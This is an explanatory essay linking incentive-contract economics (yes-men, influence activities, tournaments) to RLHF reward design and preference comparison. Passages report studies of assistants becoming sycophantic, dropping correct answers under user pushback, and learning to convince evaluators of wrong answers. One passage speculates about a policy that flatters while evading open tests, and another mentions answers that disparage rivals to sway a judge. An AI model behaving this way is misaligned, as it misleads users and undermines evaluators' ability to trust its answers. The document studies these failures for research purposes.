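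Chen and colleagues found a mistake in MacLeod's proof that the worker's pay should depend only on the boss's report. The result holds with two possible opinions if the worker's opinion adds no information to the boss's, but they found a counterexample with three possible opinions. If the worker is the better judge, the boss's cost under the best contract can depend only on the worker's report, and a worker who praises work that the boss thinks is bad loses pay. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, found that contracts are much harder to design for experts such as physicians and financial advisors, whose own information affects their pay.

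A firm that deals with the same workers for years may not need to burn money. It will pay the bonus of 60 if losing its workers' trust would cost it more than 60 in future profit. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) showed that a good objective measure can undermine the firm's promise to pay. Suppose the firm's future profit is worth 100 if the workers trust it and 30 if they don't. Trust is then worth 70, and the firm pays the bonus. If a new objective measure, such as a record of sales, would let the firm earn 50 without trust, trust is worth only 50, and the workers can no longer rely on the promise. In other cases, the two kinds of measure work together when neither would work alone.

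Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that when both sides see the same result, the best arrangement of this kind can keep the same terms every period and use only two levels of pay, one for good results and one for bad. When only the boss sees the result, the arrangement in William Fuchs's 2007 model is harsher. The boss pays a constant wage, tells the worker nothing, and dismisses him if his results over a long enough period are too poor.

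Training has nothing that plays this part and doesn't need it. The trainer loses no more by giving a high reward than a low one, so she isn't tempted to understate her opinion and has no promise to keep. A broken promise wouldn't discourage the policy either, because updates change its behavior, not what it expects to receive. The difficulty in training comes from who forms the opinion. In MacLeod's model the principal forms it herself, whereas a trainer usually buys opinions from hired raters or uses a model that learned from them.

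### Lenient and biased supervisors

Firms rely on supervisors in the same way, and supervisors often gain little from rating accurately. They tend to be lenient and give nearly everyone similar ratings. In one large company that James Medoff and Katharine Abraham studied in 1980, about 95% of managers received one of the two highest ratings.

Supervisors can also favor people they like. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that firms respond by making pay less sensitive to performance, even when workers don't mind risk. Firms also allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules, although everyone knows the rules sometimes give the wrong result, and attach wages to jobs rather than to people. It is difficult to check supervisors' decisions directly, partly because doing so can turn them into yes-men.

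In a 2009 study of a British fruit farm, Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found that managers on a fixed wage favored workers with whom they had social ties, whatever the workers' ability. After the farm introduced bonuses based on output, managers favored the most able workers instead. The study concerns the help managers gave during the work, not formal ratings, but it shows that favoritism can depend on the incentives of the person who shows it.

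Leniency matters less in training than in firms, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the update. Bunching matters more, because the update won't favor a careful answer over a careless one if the rater gives both the same score. Asking raters to choose the better of two answers avoids both problems, since they can't choose both.

Favoritism affects both scores and comparisons if the favored feature differs between answers to the same prompt. A rater who likes a warm tone, for example, will reward it under either method. The bureaucratic remedy, a written rubric that tells raters to look for particular points, would limit favoritism, but raters who follow it will sometimes mark down an answer that an unconstrained judge would correctly prefer.

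### The rater as a second agent

A rater is also an agent, and nobody sees how carefully he works. Suppose a trainer pays $1 for each comparison. A rater who skims the two answers in a minute earns $60 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes checking their facts earns $6. The trainer would then have a hidden-action problem with the rater before she begins to train the policy.

Castro-Pires (2023), in *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations*, studies a principal who must motivate a manager and a worker without seeing either's effort. The manager privately observes a signal about the worker's effort, and the principal asks her for a rating. The manager's pay must not depend on which rating she gives, or she would give whichever one paid her most. Castro-Pires also shows that a scale with two ratings does as well as any finer one.

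His result suggests that a trainer should not pay more for one verdict than for another, but it leaves open how to pay for care. Trainers commonly check whether raters agree with one another, which can make matters worse. Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a plain correct one, and four out of five skim the answers and choose the confident one. Another rater who skims agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 80% of the time, while one who checks the facts agrees only 20% of the time. If pay or future work depends on agreement, careful raters lose out even if checking takes them no effort.

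Agreement checks also miss any bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may gradually change what raters reward. For example, raters who have spent weeks reading disturbing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They write the recorded preference as an average over the states the raters were in,

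$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=E_s\big[\,p_s(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big],$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Collecting more ratings averages out states that vary around a stable norm, but not a shift that working conditions keep causing in the same direction.

Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the shift. When two answers are equally good, unbiased raters choose each half the time, so two raters agree 50% of the time. If shared conditions lead 70% of raters to choose the more emotional answer, two raters agree $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time, so the bias makes them look more reliable.

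Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, and have not measured an effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers label harmful material. Much less evidence covers people who compare answers, although some workers may do both kinds of task. Testing the idea would require records of what each rater had seen and for how long, which are usually available only to the companies that hold them.

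### Yes-men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective evaluation can lead workers to conform even when the firm wants their independent judgment. The boss needs to know something, such as the best design for a product. The worker can study the question and form a good estimate, while the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, she can compare his report only with her own view. So she pays him for agreeing with it, which gives him a reason to study the question, but only while he can't guess her view.

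For example, suppose a design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A worker who studies it reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, the boss's quick impression is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The boss pays the worker a bonus of 100 if his verdict matches her impression. The worker then picks up a hint about her impression, such as a remark in the corridor, that is accurate 80% of the time.

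| What the worker does | Matches the boss's impression | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Studies and reports what he finds | 66% | 90% |
| Repeats the hint | 80% | 62% |

Without the hint, studying raises the worker's average bonus from 50 to 66, so he studies if it costs him less than 16. With the hint, he does better to repeat it, because even if he had studied and found the hint wrong about the design, it would still match the boss's impression 67% of the time. So he has no reason to study. His verdict is now less accurate than the boss's impression but matches it more often than his honest verdict did, so his judgment would seem to the boss to have improved.

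A bigger bonus doesn't help, because repeating the hint remains the best way to earn it. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to avoid incentive pay altogether and keep its workers honest, even if they don't mind risk. He also expects decisions to be more centralized than they would be if workers had no wish to conform.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that the right contract can secure both effort and honesty. One way to do this in the example is for the boss to ask the worker to report his finding and the hint separately. She would use both reports to calculate how likely she was to form the impression she has, and pay him according to the accuracy of that probability, for instance with the deduction for stated confidence described earlier. The worker then does best to report both truthfully, and studying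 improves the prediction, although by less than half as much as it would if he had no hint. But the boss must know how reliable each report is, and she must state her own impression honestly.

A simpler remedy is for the boss to hide her opinion until the worker has reported. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses this point to criticize the model, because real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions well known. It suggests that they do so because their own superiors judge them in the same way. A boss whose subordinates all disagree with her looks foolish, so she makes sure they know what to say. A rater whose employer judges him by his agreement with other raters is in a similar position.

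In RLHF, the evaluator's opinion often can't be hidden from the policy, because it is in the prompt. A user who writes "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure" gives the policy a hint about what he would like to read.

### Influence activities

Paul Milgrom analyzed a related waste in two 1988 papers, one written with John Roberts. Employees who can affect a manager's decisions spend time trying to change her mind when they could be doing their work. Economists call these efforts influence activities. Yes-men, by contrast, tell the manager what she already thinks.

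Suppose a manager decides how much to invest in a project after hearing from the employee who proposed it. Let $k$ be how strongly the decision responds to his case. Using the information is worth $k-\tfrac12k^2$ to the firm, which would be highest at $k=1$. Each unit of lobbying gains the employee $k$, and $m$ units cost him $\tfrac12m^2$, so he lobbies until $m=k$, at a cost of $\tfrac12k^2$. The manager expects this and allows for it, so it doesn't mislead her. He lobbies anyway, because she would take a plain report for a weak case. The total gain is

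$$k-\tfrac12k^2-\tfrac12k^2=k-k^2,$$

which is highest at $k=\tfrac12$. At $k=1$, the cost of lobbying cancels the entire value of the information.

The manager should therefore commit in advance to respond to information less than it would justify. She can limit access to herself, refuse to reopen decisions, or follow a fixed rule such as seniority. This resembles Prendergast and Topel's explanation of bureaucracy, but here the rules protect the firm from its employees' lobbying, even if the manager is perfectly fair.

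A trainer can respond less to ratings by raising the KL penalty. She is worse off than the manager in one way, because the manager allows for persuasion and a reward model doesn't. The reward model's weights, learned from old judgments, stay fixed while the policy changes, so persuasive writing can distort its scores as well as waste effort. The trainer can partly correct for this by collecting new judgments of the current policy's answers and refitting the reward model, provided the people judging can see through the persuasion.

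An experiment published in 2024 suggests that people often can't tell whether a model's answer is correct. Jiaxin Wen and others trained language models with RLHF on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, and gave human evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The models became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The models are now old, and other evaluators might have more time. But nobody instructed the models to deceive anyone, and the evaluators were trying to be accurate.

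### When approval increases sycophancy

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and others found that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, meaning that they endorsed users' false beliefs. They also examined the human judgments that developers use for training and found that, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. The raters thus behaved somewhat like the boss in Prendergast's model.

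Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such judgments makes a policy more sycophantic. They start from the formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty, $\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the average of $g$ by exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

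where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. So sycophancy increases if and only if endorsing the belief goes along with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting policy endorses the belief with probability $p$, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over endorsing and correcting answers. The change is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

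When optimization is weak, whether it makes endorsing answers more common or less common depends only on whether they have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This is the covariance rule from the discussion of unmeasured qualities. With stronger optimization, rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

Suppose the starting policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the endorsing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% are charming and score 4, so endorsing answers average only 0.2. At $\beta=4$, training reduces the endorsing share to 29%. At $\beta=1$, the high scores of the few charming answers raise it to 49%. A trainer who compared the average rewards, 0.5 for corrections and 0.2 for endorsements, would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases.

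Training doesn't amplify sycophancy if correcting answers score at least as well as endorsing ones, both on average and in the upper tail. It also has little effect if the starting policy almost never endorses the belief, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. With the same rewards and $\beta=1$, a starting share of 1% would rise only to about 2%. A policy that consistently gives the right answer is therefore fairly safe, and the largest changes come where it sometimes corrects the belief and sometimes endorses it.

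Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting answer can create it. The gap depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, which gives strong preferences more weight than a count of wins would. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison out of ten. In the tenth, where the endorsing answer is dangerous, they prefer it 1% of the time. Endorsing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09. A reward model that fits these judgments perfectly therefore gives corrections the higher average reward.

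To find out how common the gap is, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or questions a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's view and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score in about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers to each prompt. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the endorsing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others.

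This supports the theory's prediction of the direction of the change. It doesn't show that RLHF makes models more sycophantic in general, because the reward models favored the correct answer on most prompts. One version of a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it, but that comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers selected answers from an existing model instead of training one to test the prediction. Wang and colleagues did train small models, using reward models that favored sycophancy only relative to true quality, and the training hardly changed sycophancy.

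A deduction for endorsing a false belief can prevent the increase. The smallest sufficient deduction is $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$, if that is positive. In the example with $\beta=1$ it is 0.80, which returns the endorsing share to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF among those no more sycophantic than the starting one. But the trainer must know which users are wrong and have a detector for endorsement that still works when the policy is trained against it. A policy could learn to imply agreement through what it emphasizes. The researchers didn't test the deduction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a program selected among answers.

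They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will mark the correction as wrong. Having someone else rate the answers corresponds to the boss hiding her opinion in Prendergast's model. This would help less if the other rater shared the mistake or preferred the answer that seemed kinder to the user. Nobody has yet reported a direct test.

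### Which part comes from ratings

Shapira and colleagues study how ratings amplify a tendency that the starting policy already has. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues measured at which stage of training the tendency begins. They tested 13 saved versions of openly published models from five lineages, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions ranged from base models, which are trained only to predict text, to finished assistants. Each answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

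Their method separates how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Firmness is the model's lead, the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the one the claim names. The push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead. A push of 3 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 2, but not that of a model with a lead of 5. Training after the base stage made leads two to twenty times larger, so finished assistants changed their answers less often than their base models, although the claim's influence on them was no smaller.

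Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. They also ranked sources by credibility in nearly the same order as the finished assistants, with a professor in the field above a stranger who is usually wrong. Base models had received no ratings, so approval can't explain this deference. Some of it may be sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence. In the earlier example, even an honest worker should give some weight to the boss's impression if the boss is right 70% of the time.

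The results were different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their answers, but every model that had gone through later training dropped the correct answer more often than its base model did. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

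Naming another answer had a stronger effect. Assistants followed a wrong suggestion on 12–52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. In several lineages, assistants gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would change its loosely held answers first. The finished Qwen2.5 assistant did roughly this, so later training does not necessarily remove the difference between firmly and loosely held answers.

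This habit may not come from approval either. The increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations and nobody rates its answers. In the Tulu 3 lineage, the fine-tuned version gave way most often, and training on preferences then made it do so less. In OLMo 2, the habit grew at every stage. The example conversations may contain assistants who apologize and change their answers, although Yao and colleagues did not identify which part of the training was responsible. They also looked only at the letter each model gave as its answer, so models that reason at length before replying may behave differently.

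### Pleasing without meaning to

Prendergast's worker reports what he expects the boss to think because he wants the bonus. Shapira and colleagues' formula includes nothing about what the policy believes or wants. Selection on approval is enough to produce a yes-man if some answers happen to agree with the user and raters score those answers higher.

The policy can also learn raters' opinions that no prompt reveals. A worker has to find out what one boss thinks, but training adapts the policy to patterns shared across hundreds of thousands of scores. If most raters prefer confident answers, or dislike hearing that a popular belief is false, the policy can learn this even when each rater hides his own view. Hiding opinions therefore removes less of the problem in training than in Prendergast's firm.

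The damage also differs. The yes-man stops studying, so nobody in the firm learns whether the design is safe. A language model that drops a correct answer when a user objects usually retains the knowledge. It gave that answer a moment earlier, and in Yao and colleagues' measurements later training mostly changed accuracy by only a few points. A user can often get the correct answer by asking without suggesting one, and a trainer may be able to change how the model responds to objections without teaching it new facts.

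Whether a policy aims to please or simply has a habit of agreeing would affect its behavior if the evaluator changed. A policy with the habit would agree even with a user who had made clear that he disliked flattery. A policy that aimed to please would argue with him, then flatter the next user. This second kind would be harder to detect, because an open test for sycophancy would find very little. Several of Yao and colleagues' lineages complied almost uniformly, which fits either kind of policy, because a user who has just named another answer presumably wants the model to agree.

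## What does a comparison between two answers reward?

Raters who must choose the better of two answers can't give every answer high marks, but an answer's reward then depends on its rival as well as on its own quality. Economists call a scheme that rewards contestants by rank, regardless of the size of their results, a rank-order tournament. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, used the idea to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills don't. In their account, the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone below him who hopes to win it.

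### How a tournament creates incentives

Two identical workers, $j$ and $k$, each produce $q=a+\varepsilon$, which is effort plus luck. The worker with the larger result gets $W_1$ and the other gets $W_2$, however close the contest was. Worker $j$ wins if the difference in luck, $\varepsilon_k-\varepsilon_j$, is smaller than his lead in effort, $a_j-a_k$. If $G$ is the probability distribution of that difference and $g$ its density, he expects

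$$W_2+(W_1-W_2)\,G(a_j-a_k)-c(a_j).$$

An extra unit of effort raises his chance of winning by $g(a_j-a_k)$, and he works until this no longer covers the cost. Since identical workers choose the same effort, the lead is zero and

$$(W_1-W_2)\,g(0)=c'(a).$$

The gap between the prizes determines effort, and their level affects only whether workers enter. In equilibrium each worker wins half the time, but would win less often by working less. If luck is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck is $g(0)=1/(2\sigma\sqrt\pi)$, so noisier results require a larger gap to produce the same effort.

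Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 to the firm, effort costs $a^2/2$, and $\sigma=0.5$. A piece rate of 1 leads a risk-neutral worker to choose the efficient effort, $a=1$. A tournament does the same if the prizes differ by 1.77, such as 1.89 and 0.11. Either way the worker earns 1 on average and keeps 0.5 after the cost of effort. Lazear and Rosen showed that a tournament can match a piece rate for risk-neutral workers in general, and that a bonus for beating a fixed standard can too. The choice then depends on what is cheapest to measure. They argue that firms use tournaments where ranking people is easier than measuring their output. Developers ask raters for comparisons for the same reason.

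Tournaments need some luck to work. With $\sigma=0.25$, the prize gap that should produce full effort is 0.89, and the loser gets 0.56. A worker who does nothing then earns about that much, more than the 0.5 he would keep by working, so the two cannot settle on full effort. Nalebuff and Stiglitz also found, in *Prizes and incentives*, that contests with little risk have no equilibrium in which both contestants choose the same effort with certainty. Training doesn't have this problem, because a policy has no cost of effort to save.

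### When a rival's result is useful

For workers who dislike risk, it matters whether luck is shared or individual. If each result also includes a shock that all contestants share, such as the state of the market, comparing two workers removes that shock but adds the rival's own luck.

Prompt difficulty is the shared shock in training. Answers to an easy prompt might score 8 on average and answers to a hard one 4. A careless answer to the easy prompt could then score 7 and a careful answer to the hard one 5, so a fixed pass mark of 6 would reward the careless answer. The table gives the variance that luck causes in an answer's result, with the variance of the answer's own luck set to 1.

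| Variance from prompt difficulty | Against a fixed standard | Against one other answer to the prompt | Against the average of seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.14 |

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes noise from differences in prompt difficulty but adds noise from luck in the rival answer. It therefore reduces noise overall when difficulty varies a lot, but not when all prompts are equally hard.

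Green and Stokey (1983) proved a general version for risk-averse workers in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*. The best individual contracts beat the best tournament when there is no shared shock, but the best tournament does better when the shock is variable enough. With enough contestants, the principal does as well as if she could see the shock, because a worker's rank in a large group very accurately measures his result net of shared conditions. She doesn't need to know how variable the shock is.

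Ranks still discard information, since they leave out how far apart the results are. As Green and Stokey report, Holmstrom showed in 1982 that the group's average result can contain all the information the results provide about the shared shock. In that case, the best contract depends only on a worker's own result and the average. Competition has no value of its own in these models, and rivals' results matter only as evidence about the conditions workers share.

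Comparison also adapts the reward to the difficulty of the task. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out that a teacher who grades by percentile can use the same scheme for tests of unknown difficulty. In their model, the shock changes how much a given effort achieves, so contestants work harder for the same prizes when the task is easy.

A trainer pays no one to bear risk, so comparing answers to the same prompt benefits her by reducing the number of samples she needs. Suppose she wants to know which of two styles of answer scores higher, and prompt difficulty adds a variance of 3 to each score. The difference between the two scores in a pair has a variance of 2 if the answers share a prompt and 8 if they don't, so she would need four times as many pairs with different prompts to get the same precision.

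### Preference judgments as a contest

Developers of RLHF usually describe raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired contests. If answers $y$ and $y'$ have scores $r$ and $r'$, raters prefer $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r')}}.$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this from a contest in which each answer has a true value, each rater adds a personal bias, and the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. This is Lazear and Rosen's tournament with logistically distributed luck, except that the luck comes from the rater rather than the work.

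The slope at a tie, $g(0)$, is 1/4, so adding 0.1 to one answer's score raises its chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. The slope falls to 0.105 when one answer leads by 2 and to 0.018 when it leads by 4. How much this affects the policy depends on how the trainer uses the judgments.

**Fitting a reward model.** In ordinary RLHF, comparisons serve only to estimate scores. The reward model then gives each new answer its score as the reward. This is a piece rate, so one more point adds the same reward whether the answer would win or lose a comparison. But the gap between two answers' scores measures how far raters agree on which is better. If 90% of raters prefer an answer with better formatting, the implied gap is $\ln 9=2.20$. If only 60% notice that one answer gives a dangerous dose and so prefer the other, the gap is $\ln 1.5=0.41$. The policy gains more than five times as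 much from better formatting as from avoiding the dangerous dose.

**Training directly on pairs.** Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, leaves out the reward model. It replaces the score with $s(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, which measures how much more likely the policy has become to give the answer. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimizes

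$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(s(y_w)-s(y_l))}\big).$$

If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when $s(A)-s(B)=\ln 3$. With $\beta=1$, this triples the probability of A relative to B, compared with the starting policy. With $\beta=0.5$, it multiplies that ratio by nine. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons cover every answer, the result is the same policy as training on a perfectly fitted reward model with a KL penalty. In practice, the pairs usually come from an earlier model and are compared before training begins, so any new habits the policy develops during training are never rated.

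**Scoring against the group.** Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compares each answer's score with the group's average, much like the update rule described earlier. This is relative performance evaluation in Holmstrom's sense. GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which brings it closer to a tournament. The best of eight answers gets a push of 2.65 whether it scores 1 and the rest score 0, or it scores 0.81 and the rest score 0.80.

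### Ranks as the reward

Some recent methods use an answer's rank, or its share of wins within the group, as the reward. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, lists several, including Pref-GRPO for image generation and ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO for language agents. Yu's own method applies the idea to tasks with many steps. Several attempts start from the same state, and at chosen moments a judge decides which attempt did better from that point on, without giving the learner a score.

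Let $W(y)$ be the probability that an answer beats another answer drawn from the current policy, minus the probability that it loses. In Yu's analysis of a single step, the expected update pushes each answer in proportion to $W(y)$. If quality has no random component, only a policy that always gives a best answer is stable. Progress toward that policy may not be steady, because a common second-best answer can gain faster than a rare best one by beating everything else. A random search over 200,000 cases found this in 3.2% of them.

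Some kinds of judging error do more harm than others. If a judge independently reverses each verdict with probability 25%, the expected push is halved. Errors that occur mostly between nearly equal answers rarely affect clear comparisons, and a preference for whichever answer comes first averages out if the order is random. In Yu's experiments, independent reversals at a 25% rate ruined training, while the other two kinds of error at the same rate hardly affected it.

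Yu tested the method in six simulated environments and wrote down the criteria for the main claims before running them.

- Comparisons cost no detectable performance relative to numerical scores given at the same moments.
- Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons did no better, and did worse when rewards for individual steps explained the comparisons poorly.
- Language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing two attempts than when scoring each one alone, and the stronger judge had the larger advantage.
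- A tenth of the comparisons was enough if the judge compared all attempts at a few moments.

The method performed worse than standard training with numerical rewards on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In a pilot with a language-model judge, all five policies learned a requirement that the hand-written reward had left out, but they landed the craft far less often than policies trained on error-free comparisons. Early in training nearly every attempt fails, and the judge did little better than chance at picking which failure was closer to success. This is a single-author draft about small control tasks, so it provides little evidence about how rank rewards affect the truthfulness or usefulness of a language model's answers.

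### Which faults of tournaments survive in training?

Employees in a tournament may sabotage one another, because lowering a rival's result by one unit helps as much as raising one's own. This kind of sabotage doesn't normally arise between two answers to the same prompt, because neither can change the other. It could arise if competing AI agents work in the same files. A milder form is possible when a judge reads both answers together, since a sentence such as "Answers that disagree with this one contain a common error" may lower the judge's opinion of the other answer.

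Collusion is also much less of a problem in feedback training. Lazear and Rosen note that workers who agreed to share the prizes would make no effort. Such an agreement can't be enforced between two samples from one policy, because if a better answer appears, it wins and training reinforces it. But if a policy always gives the same poor answer, every comparison is a tie and the policy learns nothing.

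Uneven contests discourage both sides because effort is unlikely to change the result. Lazear and Rosen found that mixing workers of different ability generally makes one type work too much and the other too little, and that a handicap can correct this when abilities are known. A policy that competes with its own samples is evenly matched on average, but incentives weaken if a trainer compares its answers with those of a much stronger model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that trails by 4 points wins 1.8% of the time, and improving it by one point raises this only to 4.7%. Against an equal rival, the same improvement raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

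Comparing two answers can reward risk-taking. Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that a contest can lead cautious agents to adopt riskier methods, which they count as an advantage when those methods are also more profitable. In training, the riskier methods may be worse. Yu gives an example with one action that always earns 0 and another that earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action loses 1.1 on average but wins 90% of comparisons with the safe one, so rewarding wins favors it. GRPO also favored the risky action in all 20 of Yu's runs, because it divides by the group's spread, which shrinks the effect of the rare large loss. Only training on the plain score minus the average led to the safe action.

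When a method rewards only the best of eight answers, even symmetric risk raises an answer's chance of winning. An answer with the same average quality as its seven rivals but twice the spread comes first 26% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an ordinary answer. With only two answers, the extra spread would not raise its chance of winning.

### When both answers are wrong

A comparison has to produce a winner or a tie, even if neither answer deserves a reward. Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly with probability $p$, and its wrong answers are equally likely to be confident or plain. Raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, whether the wrong one is confident or plain. Between two wrong answers, they prefer the confident one to the plain one 80% of the time. The table shows each answer's wins minus its losses, the quantity $W$ that Yu's update uses.

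| Chance of a right answer | Right | Confident and wrong | Plain and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +0.77 | +0.26 | −0.32 |
| 20% | +0.64 | +0.08 | −0.40 |
| 50% | +0.40 | −0.25 | −0.55 |

The comparisons push confident wrong answers up whenever the policy is right less than about 27% of the time, whereas an answer key would push both kinds of wrong answer down in every row. In the first row, 92% of comparisons are between two wrong answers. Each right answer gets the strongest push, but right answers are so rare that the total push toward confident wrong answers is four times the total push toward right ones.

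This happens even though the raters judge well whenever one of the answers is right. If the policy learns to answer correctly often enough, confident errors start losing comparisons. If it can't find the right answer, training only makes it more confident.

Letting raters declare a tie helps. Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that a contest usually improves if a contestant must beat the rival by a minimum gap to rank above him. If raters called every pair of wrong answers a tie, confident errors would do worse in all three rows. But raters who can recognize that both answers are wrong could mark each one wrong, so the trainer wouldn't need a contest to judge correctness. She could use comparisons only to choose among answers that have passed a check.

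### What comparisons can recover

A fitted reward model has the same problem. The central result of *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) is that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to data that don't follow it produces the closest Bradley–Terry model, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

The raters above don't obey it, because no set of scores reproduces all three of their preferences. With $p$ at 4%, the best fit gives right answers a score of 3.06, confident errors 1.36 and plain errors 0. It predicts that right answers beat confident errors 84.5% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. A policy trained on these scores with $\beta=1$ would be right 27% of the time instead of 4%, but confident errors would also rise from 48% of answers to 58%.

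Pukdee and colleagues also state that the model fits exactly when the preferences look as if someone had drawn the winner from a distribution of good answers and the loser, independently, from a distribution of bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. Preferences that run in a circle can never fit exactly. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margin, the best-fitting scores are equal and the reward model learns nothing from their choices.

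The amount of data the fit needs depends on how clear the preferences are and on which answers the raters compare. If they compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, more data won't show how the two groups compare.

Comparisons are also sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling, where each answer usually appears in one comparison, with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million votes, about 26,000 per chatbot. The reward model therefore has to score an answer by features it shares with other answers, so a new answer scores higher when it resembles past winners.

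Even with unlimited data, comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant. When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant. These constants do no harm in training that subtracts a group average, but they make scores for different prompts hard to compare. Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing answers across prompts, which would put the scores on a common scale but let prompt difficulty influence the judgments again.

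Raters who hold different values raise another difficulty. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) treat raters as voters and ask whether the fitted scores respect their votes. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can rank an answer below one that every voter likes less. It can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when another ranking would agree with the majority on every pair. The proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the weights that suit most comparisons can force the wrong order on a particular pair. They cite earlier work in which fitting without this restriction always respected unanimous preferences, although it could still contradict majorities. They also designed a voting rule that avoids both failures.

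Scores that fit well on average don't guarantee a good policy either. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) showed that the fitted scores can approach the true ones while a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer stays well short of the best. An answer that appeared in very few comparisons may have won them by luck and so have too high a score. There are cases where this happens however many comparisons the trainer collects. Zhu and colleagues propose lowering the scores of answers that the data hardly cover, which makes the shortfall shrink as the data grow.

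Tournaments can also help decide which comparisons to collect. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated raters who compared 100 items with known values. Their method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players with similar scores meet, and picks the pairs whose outcome is least certain. Bradley–Terry fitting on random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform this method, which used fewer than 2,500 on average. However, the method needs each round's results to choose the next pairs, and it compares each item many times, whereas in most preference data each answer is compared only once.

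## How do occasional checks deter false reports?

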